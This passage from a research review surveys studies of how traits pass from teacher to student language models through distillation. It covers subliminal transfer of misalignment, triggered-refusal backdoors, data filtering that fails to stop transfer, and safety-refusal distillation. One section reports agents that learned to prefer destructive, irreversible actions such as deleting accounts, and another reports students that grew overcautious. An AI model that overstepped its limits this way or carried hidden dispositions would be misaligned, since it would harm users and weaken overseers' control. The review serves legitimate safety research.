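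A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its output on number prompts is a + 0.5b and its fondness for owls is b. Training the teacher to love owls changes the weights by (1, 2), which raises its output on number prompts by 2. The student trains only on numbers. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by (0.2, 0.1), so its fondness for owls rises by 0.1.

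Suppose a student with a different design, whose output on number prompts is a − 0.5b, trains on the same number output. The training step that raises its output is (0.2, −0.1), which also lowers its preference for owls. The first model linked numbers and owls only because of how its weights happened to store both, and a model with different weights links them differently.

The argument covers only a small step, and it gives the direction of the movement but not the distance. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights and v is zero.

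### How small preferences accumulate

The trait-direction account of Liu and colleagues does cover teachers made with a system prompt. It begins with a quantity they call the preference gap, which measures how much more likely a response becomes under the biased prompt than under neutral ones:

G = log P(response | biased prompt) − average of log P(response | neutral prompt)

A teacher with the biased prompt tends to write responses that the prompt makes more likely, so the average gap over its own responses is positive. This average is a KL divergence, which is never negative. For example, suppose the biased prompt raises the chance of the digit 7 at some point in a list from 30% to 31%. The gap is +0.033 when the teacher writes a 7 and −0.014 when it writes anything else, so the average is 0.31 × 0.033 − 0.69 × 0.014, or about 0.0002. One list gives the student almost no information about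 the preference, but across thousands of lists the preference pushes the student the same way on average, while much of the noise cancels out.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as drift along a trait direction. They estimate the direction from the difference between a model's behavior under the biased prompt and under neutral ones. Then they track how far the student moves along it during training, when the student has no special prompt. At the start of training, an example's gap only weakly predicted how far that example would move the student (correlations between 0.05 and 0.27). Over 200 training steps, groups of examples with larger gaps produced more drift (correlations between 0.77 and 0.85). Each correlation rests on only ten training runs, but the pattern held for two traits in both Qwen and Llama.

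The best evidence for the account comes from an experiment in which the researchers penalized the student whenever it drifted too far along the trait direction, and otherwise let it train as usual. In Qwen, the penalty reduced owl preference after training from 30.7% to 1.7% and misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, it lowered accuracy by about four points. The method works only for a trait that the developer already suspects and can describe in a prompt.

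The Llama student drifted toward misalignment but gave misaligned answers only 0.6% of the time, so a model can move some way toward a disposition before its answers show it.

Liu and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers in other model families, pairing Qwen, Llama and Gemma 3 12B in every combination. From each teacher's lists, they chose the quarter with the largest gaps, as measured with the student. The share of misaligned answers reached 45.2% for a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher and 8.2% for Gemma with Gemma, but stayed below 1% in all six mixed pairs. Owl preference ranged from 6.8% to 29.3% when the models matched and never exceeded 2.2% in a mixed pair. Hidden signals in numbers therefore seem to transfer mostly when the teacher and student are the same model, as the argument about weights predicts.

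### Imprinting

Developers rarely distill on numbers, and DeepSeek's teacher and students came from different families. *Imprinting* used a setup closer to these conditions, with teachers that answered ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions and students that started from other models.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people to reach a goal and the other to avoid that risk. These two versions and the unaltered model then acted as teachers and answered 16,364 STEM questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three teachers had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

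The students were tested on ManagerBench. In each scenario, the model manages an operation and must choose between an action that serves its objective and one that avoids a stated risk of harm to people. Harm avoidance is the percentage of scenarios in which the model avoids the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
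| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart. Their students ended 27.7 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 points apart for Granite, so most of the difference between the teachers passed to the students through correct answers to questions unrelated to safety. The Granite result is clearer evidence of transfer between model families because IBM made Granite, while Alibaba made both Qwen2.5-7B and the teacher, which it trained partly on text written by Qwen2.5 models.

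A third student, Ministral 8B, followed the same pattern with the Qwen3 teachers. It had shown almost no subliminal learning from number lists or chess moves, so a model that learns little from one kind of data can still pick up a disposition from another. Perhaps any model can learn a disposition from the word choice and emphasis in ordinary-language answers, while the signal in numbers depends on the quirks of one set of weights. Nobody has yet tested that explanation directly.

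Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were also less willing to take a useful action when only property was at risk, so they had become more cautious overall rather than better at telling the two situations apart. In a separate test of tool use under pressure, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose a tool with an openly harmful name more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher did. The results were less consistent when the same tool had an innocent name.

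The students showed no consistent difference in compliance on two benchmarks of harmful requests. Granite, for example, complied with 7.0% of HarmBench requests after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 9.0% after training with the unaltered one. The two altered teachers themselves complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the HarmBench requests, so the students had little difference to learn, and the result doesn't rule out that refusals can pass from teacher to student. It does show that the students' willingness to accept a risk of harm changed without a consistent change in their willingness to answer harmful requests.

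The effect also depended on the teacher's model family. The researchers repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions were 26.8 points apart, nearly as far apart as the Qwen3 versions. Transfer was weaker than with Qwen3, and Granite's students showed little separation. A difference between teachers therefore isn't enough to predict a difference between students, and the cause of the weaker transfer is unknown.

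### Divergence tokens and rewriting

Simon Schrodi and colleagues had earlier traced subliminal learning to a small number of divergence tokens, which occur where two teachers with different dispositions, given the same text so far, would choose different next tokens. In the Qwen3 teachers' answers, about 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and they fell on ordinary words such as "how", "rather", "hold" and "outcome". A given word was a divergence token only in some contexts. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, for example, "how" was one in 35% of the places where it appeared.

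*Imprinting* tested how much these tokens matter by leaving them out of the training loss, so the student still read them but was not trained to produce them. As a control, the paper did the same with an equal number of other tokens chosen at random.

| Student | Gap with all tokens | Gap without random tokens | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
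| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 29% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Granite, and the students' scores on held-out questions did not change significantly. In Schrodi and colleagues' number experiments, leaving them out had removed most of the effect. Ordinary answers may carry more of the signal outside these tokens than number sequences do, because a position counts as a divergence token only if the teachers' top choices differ, and teachers could agree on the most likely word but give it different probabilities.

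Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the effect either. The researchers had each of the three student models rewrite the answers, then trained new students on the rewritten versions. In every combination, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still more harm-avoidant than the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

The model that rewrote the teacher's answers also affected the student's harm avoidance. After training on the unaltered teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B was 14.5 points less harm-avoidant than before if Ministral had rewritten them and 18.6 points more harm-avoidant if Granite had, a difference of 33 points.

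Later safety training, which used direct preference optimization on general safety examples, raised harm avoidance in all the students but did not erase the difference. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance ended at 39.3% if its teacher had been harm-accepting and at 52.1% if its teacher had been unaltered. For Granite, the figures were 65.5% and 72.5%.

### Sampled text or the teacher's probabilities

The form of distillation determines which traits can pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* compared triggered refusals, a type of backdoor (a hidden conditional behavior), with a broad trait, extra knowledge of a benchmark. The training data was either number lists or general questions and answers.

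| What the student learned from | Gain on GPQA (points) | Gain on ARC-Challenge (points) | Refusals when the trigger appeared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled number lists | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Sampled general answers | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Probabilities on number lists | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Probabilities on general answers | 4.8 | 2.5 | 31.0 |

The students already refused 2.2% of the prompts with a trigger before distillation, so sampled text transmitted none of the backdoor. When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, the highest refusal rate was 85.5%, for a student the same size as its teacher and a trigger made of words common in ordinary text. Those words appear throughout the training data, and each appearance may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. A sampled answer would almost never show such a small increase, but the probabilities include it every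 time.

The benchmark results are less solid. GPQA questions have four options, and the students started between 24% and 29%, little better than guessing. Only one student had a control. It gained 3.5 points when trained on number lists from the knowledgeable teacher and two points when trained on lists from a teacher without the extra knowledge, a difference of three questions. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the same student scored 8.9 points higher with the knowledgeable teacher than with the ordinary one. Most of the experiments used a single training run.

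A student with its teacher's backdoor may not have learned it from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put the trigger in 5% of the training prompts, as an attacker might, and trained some students on the same prompts with no teacher. They scored each student on selectivity, its refusal rate on prompts with the real trigger minus its refusal rate on prompts with a similar meaningless string.

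When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, Llama students scored 0.91 with a teacher and 0.89 without one, and Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77. Both learned the backdoor from 150 poisoned examples and would have done so with any teacher. Only the smallest student, a 0.5B Qwen model, needed its teacher, scoring 0.51 with it and 0.01 without. Most of that help came through the teacher's text, since students trained without its probabilities still scored 0.40.

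When the trigger could appear anywhere in the prompt, students were less selective than their teachers in all nine cases. Some had failed to learn the backdoor, and others had learned to refuse in response to unfamiliar strings in general. Testing only with the real trigger would miss the second group.

### On-policy distillation

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that on-policy distillation is not safer, even though the student never trains on anything the teacher wrote. They trained teachers to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students were copies of the original, well-behaved model, and they learned from the teachers on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the training text, a separate model removed anything misaligned from it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers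 from Llama 3.1 8B students, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| Form of distillation | Trained on varied harmless prompts | Trained on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy | 67.2 | 24.5 |

On-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than sampled text did with varied prompts, and about the same amount with math problems. One possible reason is that the student occasionally writes a misaligned answer and the teacher rewards it. To test this, the researchers deleted such answers, about 15% to 20% of the samples, before the student could learn from them. The student became just as misaligned, so the teacher seems to shift the student through the scores it gives to ordinary words.

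In distillation, one model can write the text and another can score it, so the researchers also tested the two roles separately. They trained one Qwen3-14B teacher on bad medical tutoring and another on bad sports summaries. Students that learned from the medical teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on that teacher's own text and 51.7% when trained on the sports teacher's text. For students that learned from the sports teacher's probabilities, the rates were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical teacher's. The misalignment rate depended on which teacher supplied the probabilities and hardly on which one wrote the text.

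The amount of misalignment transferred still depended on the data. Math problems transferred less than half as much as varied prompts, despite providing more than six times as many samples. Even students trained on correct reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, were misaligned 21.8% of the time when a misaligned teacher supplied the probabilities. The teacher's own solutions gave 28.0% in the same comparison, but the paper's figure elsewhere is 31.8%, so the advantage of the teacher's own text is uncertain.

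These students shared their starting weights with the teacher, which should make transfer easy. *Imprinting* tested on-policy distillation between different models, with the Qwen3-32B teachers scoring what the students wrote. Students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the harm-avoiding teacher ended 7.4 points apart for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 points apart for Granite. Both gaps are statistically significant but much smaller than the 27.7 and 23.5 points from training on sampled text. The two experiments used different questions, so the form of distillation may not be the only reason.

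### Thresholds in the teacher-student pairing

Released teachers are unlikely to be as extreme as those in most of these experiments, so it matters whether a mild flaw passes on in proportion or not at all. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals to five different degrees, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student of the same model on the answers. They then sent 100 harmful requests to teacher and student and counted the unsafe answers, which gives the attack success rate. Their transfer ratio is

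(student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

so 0 means that none of the damage passed on and 1 means that all of it did. The table leaves out the mildest setting, which barely changed the teachers.

| Damage to the teacher's refusals | Llama-2-7B teacher (%) | Llama-2-7B student (%) | Ratio | Qwen2.5-7B teacher (%) | Qwen2.5-7B student (%) | Ratio |
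|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, and then the student's attack success rate jumped from 5% to 25%. The Qwen student got steadily worse as its teacher did. König and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training withstands small pushes but not large ones, though they did not test this explanation. With only 100 requests and one automated judge, differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the jump in Llama and the steady rise in Qwen are too large to be chance. In the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers were garbled.

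Llama models can be susceptible to this kind of transfer. Liu and colleagues found almost no misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B after training on numbers, while Askin and colleagues found 57.6% misalignment in the same model after training on ordinary text. Their teachers and tests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is big enough to suggest that the type of training data matters as well as the model.

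### Agents trained on cleaned records

Agents are models that act through tools, such as commands that search a database or delete a file. Developers often train a small agent on records of what a larger one did, and remove any record that contains an unsafe action. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether this filtering works. Their teacher preferred irreversible actions, such as deleting an account, to reversible ones, such as suspending it. The teacher wrote plans for harmless tasks, and a filter discarded every plan that mentioned a destructive action.

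The teacher and students were all Llama 3.1 8B models. The researchers gave the students ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service. In one version the student only stated its plan, and in the other it acted over several steps and saw the results. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and another from a teacher trained on the destructive teacher's tasks with reversible actions substituted.

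| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only (%) | Destructive first choice, several steps (%) | Episodes that destroyed something (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls show that some of the apparent transfer in the plan-only test did not come from the teacher's disposition. Training on short, direct plans taught the students to commit to an action immediately, and some of those actions happened to be destructive. When the agents could look around before acting, this effect almost disappeared in the controls, but the destructive teacher's student still chose a destructive action 20 percentage points more often than the control trained on reversible actions.

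The results varied widely between training runs. In the plan-only test, three students trained the same way chose the destructive option 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on the Llama teacher's plans averaged 25.5% across three runs, up from 16.2% before distillation, but one run ended below the starting rate, so this is weak evidence for transfer between model families. In a more realistic test with a real command line, the student made the unsafe choice in only 2 of 26 tasks, and Dang and colleagues don't rely on that result.

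Better filtering did not stop the transfer. A second model checked 1,200 cleaned plans for signs of destruction and found one, which the keyword filter had missed. Students trained without that plan were as destructive as before. The filter may have contributed to the transfer. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, depending on the run, and almost none of the controls'. A student could therefore have learned something about the teacher from which tasks remained that no single plan reveals. This can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

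The students kept some of their earlier safety training and nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly prohibited destruction. A teacher that was destructive only when given a trigger phrase did not pass that behavior on, which fits the finding that sampled text seldom carries backdoors. However, the researchers had trained this teacher less strongly.

### From implanted traits to released models

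These experiments show that a teacher's disposition can reach a student through data that looks harmless. They are weaker evidence about how much of a released student's disposition comes from its teacher, because in most of them researchers made the teachers differ as much as possible in one respect, while released teachers differ in many smaller ways. If other models behave like Llama 2, a teacher with slightly weak refusals might pass on none of that weakness, but if they behave like Qwen2.5, the student would pick up about a third of it.

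The best evidence about natural dispositions comes from the rewriting test in *Imprinting*, which used two unaltered teachers, Ministral and Granite. Students trained on Ministral's rewriting and on Granite's differed by 33 points, as large a difference as any the altered teachers produced. Ordinary models can therefore push a student in opposite directions without anyone intending it. But the two rewriters may also have changed the style, length or difficulty of the answers, so the difference may not reflect the rewriters' attitudes to harm.

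The released students also resemble different experiments. DeepSeek's students learned from text sampled from a teacher in another model family, as the students in *Imprinting* did. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's data may have taught some refusals openly and most of its students had no earlier chat training to counteract the teacher's influence. Qwen3's small models learned partly through on-policy distillation from larger models with different weights, which produced the smaller gaps of seven to nine points. Llama 3.2 comes closest to the shared starting point that Cloud and colleagues describe, since it started from Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of its teachers. But those teachers were probably base models, with few chat dispositions to pass on.

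Later training can change what a student learns in distillation. In *Imprinting*, preference training after distillation cut the gap between students of the unaltered and harm-accepting teachers by about a tenth for Qwen2.5-7B and by more than half for Granite. If Google's and Meta's later safety training worked as well, their teachers' influence on their students should be smaller than in DeepSeek's students, which got no such training, but some may remain.

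Chance also makes it hard to infer a teacher's influence from released models. Dang and colleagues' three students were trained with the same recipe but ended up 51 points apart. Developers normally release only one student of each size, so a difference between two released models could come from their teachers or from chance in training.

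## Can a teacher's safety training be passed on deliberately?

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's disposition although nobody put it into the training data. Developers can also transfer safe behavior deliberately, by having a safe teacher answer harmful requests and training the student on its refusals. This has lowered the success rate of attacks on some students by more than 50 percentage points, but it has also made several models less safe. The result depends largely on what the teacher writes besides the refusal and on how safe the student was before training.

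### Refusals without the reasoning behind them

Most safety training is in English, and models tend to be less safe in other languages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this with distillation. (This group, led by Max Zhang, is not the China Unicom team.) They gave about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned three chat models on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher, o1-mini, answered only 3.1% of these test prompts unsafely.

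The table shows the students' attack success rates and GSM8K math scores, in percent. The "simple refusals" columns come from a follow-up experiment.

| Student | Attack success before | After all of o1-mini's answers | After simple refusals only | GSM8K before | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
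| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Training on a safer model's answers raised attack success by up to 16.6 percentage points. The rise for Llama is noise, since four training runs ended between 11.7% and 13.9%, on both sides of the starting rate. The rises for Gemma, which averaged 19.7% over five runs, and Qwen3, which averaged 8.6%, are real. Gemma's rate was similar (19.8%) when the researchers trained all its weights instead of using LoRA. Attack success also rose in larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama 2 13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

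One possible cause is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. Using Gemma 3 12B as a judge, Max Zhang and colleagues classified 57.2% of the answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline, meaning technically safe but discussing the sensitive subject at length. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned the motorways and the fall in unemployment, then explained why they can't be separated from the regime's crimes. The fine-tuned Gemma copied the balanced tone and listed antisemitism among the ideas that had "resonated" with Germans.

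When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen3 became safer than they were at the start. Gemma still got worse, but by 7 points instead of 16.6. Borderline refusals are probably part of the problem, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The simple set also left out the remaining 9.7% of answers, a category that includes gibberish and answers that comply with the request. The first round of training used o1-mini's answers unfiltered, so some of the damage may come from plainly unsafe ones.

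Removing those answers did not restore the students' lost mathematical ability. All three students lost between four and nine points on GSM8K in both versions, which suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow set of refusals makes a model forget other things. Max Zhang and colleagues also blame the missing reasoning. Students see o1-mini's refusals but not the chain of thought behind them, so they may learn how a refusal sounds without learning which requests to refuse.

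### Deliberative alignment

In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*.

1. Developers collect harmful and harmless prompts and label each with a category, such as self-harm or privacy.
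2. They give a reasoning model each prompt together with the written policy for its category. The self-harm policy, for example, tells the model to refuse instructions, respond with compassion and suggest a helpline.
3. The model reasons about which rules apply and then answers. A second model discards unsafe answers.
4. The developers delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the student on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The student has to apply the rules without seeing them.
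5. Often they finish with reinforcement learning.

At OpenAI, the same model could both write the reasoning and learn from it. Other groups have since used the method to pass safe behavior from a stronger model to a weaker one, which is a form of response distillation.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with six small chat models as students and seven teachers, which were Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, the largest of their three tests, with 2,000 prompts. It omits the sixth student, Gemma 3 1B, because the paper's results don't include its rate before training.

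| Teacher | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.1 | 51.1 | 18.7 | 24.8 | 35.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 17.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 | 26.5 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 20.8 | 44.1 | 25.1 | 15.4 |
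| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 35.5 | 21.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 19.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 20.4 | 35.5 | 54.2 |

The student became safer in 22 of the 35 pairings and less safe in the other 13, a few of those by only a point or two. Llama 3.2 1B became less safe on all three tests when its teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B or R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

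A more capable teacher did not close the gap. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were no safer. Averaged over the five students, attack success fell from 35.6% to 16.8% with the 8B teacher but only to 25.5% with the 70B one, and it rose to 43.0% with QwQ-32B. This may be partly because the filter removes unsafe answers before the student sees them. A less safe teacher then contributes fewer examples rather than worse ones, and the remaining differences are in how the teachers write. QwQ's text seems to have been especially hard to learn from, since its 1.5B student also scored only 5.7% on GSM8K. Reasoning that ran past the 2,048-token limit could explain both results, but the paper doesn't test that.

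The teacher's size did affect the student's capability. The 14B student scored 44.2% on GSM8K after learning from the 1.5B teacher and 87.1% after learning from the 32B teacher.

### Unsafe answers and the starting checkpoint

The safety that students do learn this way is unreliable. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where the first answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers one explanation. A model refused or complied much more consistently when its reasoning was held fixed, so the reasoning accounts for much of the variation. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome depended on the opening sentence of the reasoning, while in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b it developed gradually over the whole reasoning text. The paper conjectures that a distilled student copies the form of deliberation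 without its full function, though comparing two models that differ in so many ways can't confirm this.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the student's starting checkpoint, which here was a chat model. For each answer of L tokens, they averaged the KL divergence between the trained student and the starting checkpoint:

(1/L) Σ KL(student ‖ starting checkpoint)

Unsafe answers had a lower average, meaning that the starting checkpoint would have written something similar. A comparison of the models' internal activations separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly. If h is the vector of activations at the last token of the answer, the similarity is

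(h_student · h_start) / (|h_student| |h_start|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Unsafe answers scored higher.

Their repair has the student write eight answers to each prompt, then uses this score to return the one least similar to the starting checkpoint. The table gives the average change across all the pairings, relative to the rate or score with a single answer.

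| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, DAN | −28.2% | −21.9% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | −31.3% | −35.3% |
| Attack success, StrongREJECT | −35.4% | −48.0% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | −7.6% | −5.3% |
| Accuracy, MMLU (a subset) | −11.4% | −9.7% |

These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 14%, and the effect varies a lot between pairings. On WildJailbreak, the 14B student of the 32B teacher fell from 21.0% to 7.9%, while Llama 3.2 1B, after learning from the 70B teacher, fell only from 47.3% to about 44%. The repair also requires eight answers instead of one and a second model in memory. Losing a tenth of the MMLU score is noticeable, although Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of capability minimal.

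The link to the starting checkpoint is real but has two possible explanations. The paper's explanation is that the student keeps unsafe habits from that checkpoint. In its favor, the method did almost nothing for ordinary chat models compared with their pretrained versions, with changes between −0.5% and 2.3%, so the pattern seems specific to distilled reasoning. The other possibility is that the score detects a style of refusal. Safety training teaches a student a distinctive way of refusing that the starting checkpoint lacked, so any answer without it, harmful or not, would look more like the starting checkpoint. This would also explain why choosing answers by the score lowers results on harmless questions.

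### Which teacher to use

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, found that the teacher had a much larger effect. They trained the student, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on only 1,000 examples. In each, the teacher explains what harmful aim a jailbreak prompt conceals, how the prompt conceals it and why a model should refuse, and then refuses. The table gives attack success rates on four benchmarks.

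| Teacher | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 79.75 | 67.09 | 54.20 | 65.77 | 81.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 14.25 | 6.07 | 4.40 | 1.92 | 85.44 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning version | 51.25 | 17.25 | 25.80 | 9.62 | 84.38 |
| The student itself | 76.75 | 60.70 | 53.45 | 57.31 | 80.52 |

Training on explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered the student's average attack success rate across the four benchmarks from 66.7% to 6.7%. Explanations from Qwen3-235B lowered it to 26.0%, and the student's own explanations only to 62.1%. Shen and colleagues conclude that explanations from a strong teacher are essential. But the comparison favors DeepSeek-V3.2, because the researchers also used that model to build the training prompts and kept the ones that succeeded against it. Its lead over Qwen3-235B may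 be due as much to the prompts as to the teacher.

This result conflicts less with Pathmanathan and Huang's than it seems to. Most of their teachers were themselves distilled from R1 and were not much safer than the models they taught. Shen and colleagues used models with hundreds of billions of parameters to teach a 7B model. A teacher far stronger than the student may help even if moderate differences among teachers don't.

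Self-generated data also works better than the last row suggests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own safety examples under an instruction to refuse, and reports that larger teachers do not consistently give a better balance of safety and reasoning. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, 1,000 examples made this way cut the average attack success rate against the 7B student to 31.3%. The 7B model can learn from its own refusals, though it apparently can't explain jailbreaks well enough to learn from its own explanations.

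In the same experiments, when Shen and colleagues kept the prompts but trained the student on the teacher's refusals alone, without the explanations, attack success fell only to 62.6%. It was between 30% and 34% when they left out any one of the three parts of the explanation. This supports Max Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that a student learns little from refusals without the reasoning behind them, at least when the request is disguised.

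### Further safety training for the R1 students

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three more R1 students and four small Qwen3 models on their 1,000 examples. The attack success rates below are averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success before | After | GSM8K before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.2 | 27.8 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 6.7 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
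| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.2 | 10.1 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 56.9 | 20.6 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.9 | 10.4 | 72.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.1 | 7.1 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.9 | 3.8 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 3.2 | 94.5 | 90.4 |

All eight models became much safer, as the R1 students did after China Unicom's retraining, so their weak refusals were not an inevitable result of being small or distilled. The R1 students improved slightly on GSM8K, while all four Qwen3 models scored lower, the smallest by more than ten points. Shen and colleagues suggest that the R1 students had already learned DeepSeek's style of reasoning and could therefore learn more of it without harming their performance. *ThinkSafe* is consistent with this explanation, since two student models of similar size but different families still lost reasoning ability when they trained on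 each other's safety data.

The reductions may be smaller than the table implies. Shen and colleagues had a second judge recheck the 252 HarmBench prompts on which the 7B student had gone from unsafe to safe. The second judge also rated the new answer safe in 246 cases, but rated the old answer unsafe in only 146. The students are clearly safer, but the first judge may have overstated how unsafe they were originally.

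### When safety transfers

Refusals in the training data are not enough to make a student safer, because a student that already refuses most harmful requests has little room to improve and can get worse. The models that Max Zhang and colleagues made less safe had started with attack success rates between 3% and 7%, close to o1-mini's 3.1%. Llama 3.2 1B was the safest of the five students in the deliberative alignment table before training, and six of the seven teachers raised its attack success rate. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which started near 50%, improved by more than 20 points with every teacher except QwQ-32B. Shen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe and still improved with well-explained refusals, though its starting rate of 22.9% left more room for improvement than Gemma 2 had. Developers can easily compare the teacher's and student's rates before training by testing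 both on the same harmful requests.

A student can also learn to refuse too much, a risk that mathematics scores don't measure. *SafeSteer* (2026) tested this with on-policy distillation from a teacher steered so strongly toward refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Across four model families, the students became safer but refused harmless instructions no more often than their starting checkpoints did. It is doubtful that logit distillation is as selective. Max Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous paper, then under review, in which training on a teacher's probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than training on its text.

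## What do distilled models do to a trend plotted against size?

Most distilled models are small, so a researcher who fits a single trend against size to both distilled and undistilled models attributes part of distillation's effect to size.

### A fit that leaves distillation out

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size, so that x rises by 1 when the parameter count rises tenfold. Let B be a measured behavior, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, and let D be 1 for a distilled model and 0 for any other. Suppose that

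B = a + b·x + d·D + e

Here a is a constant, b is the change in B for each tenfold increase in size, and d is the offset, or how much distillation changes B at a fixed size. The last term, e, covers everything else that affects B and is assumed to be unrelated to size.

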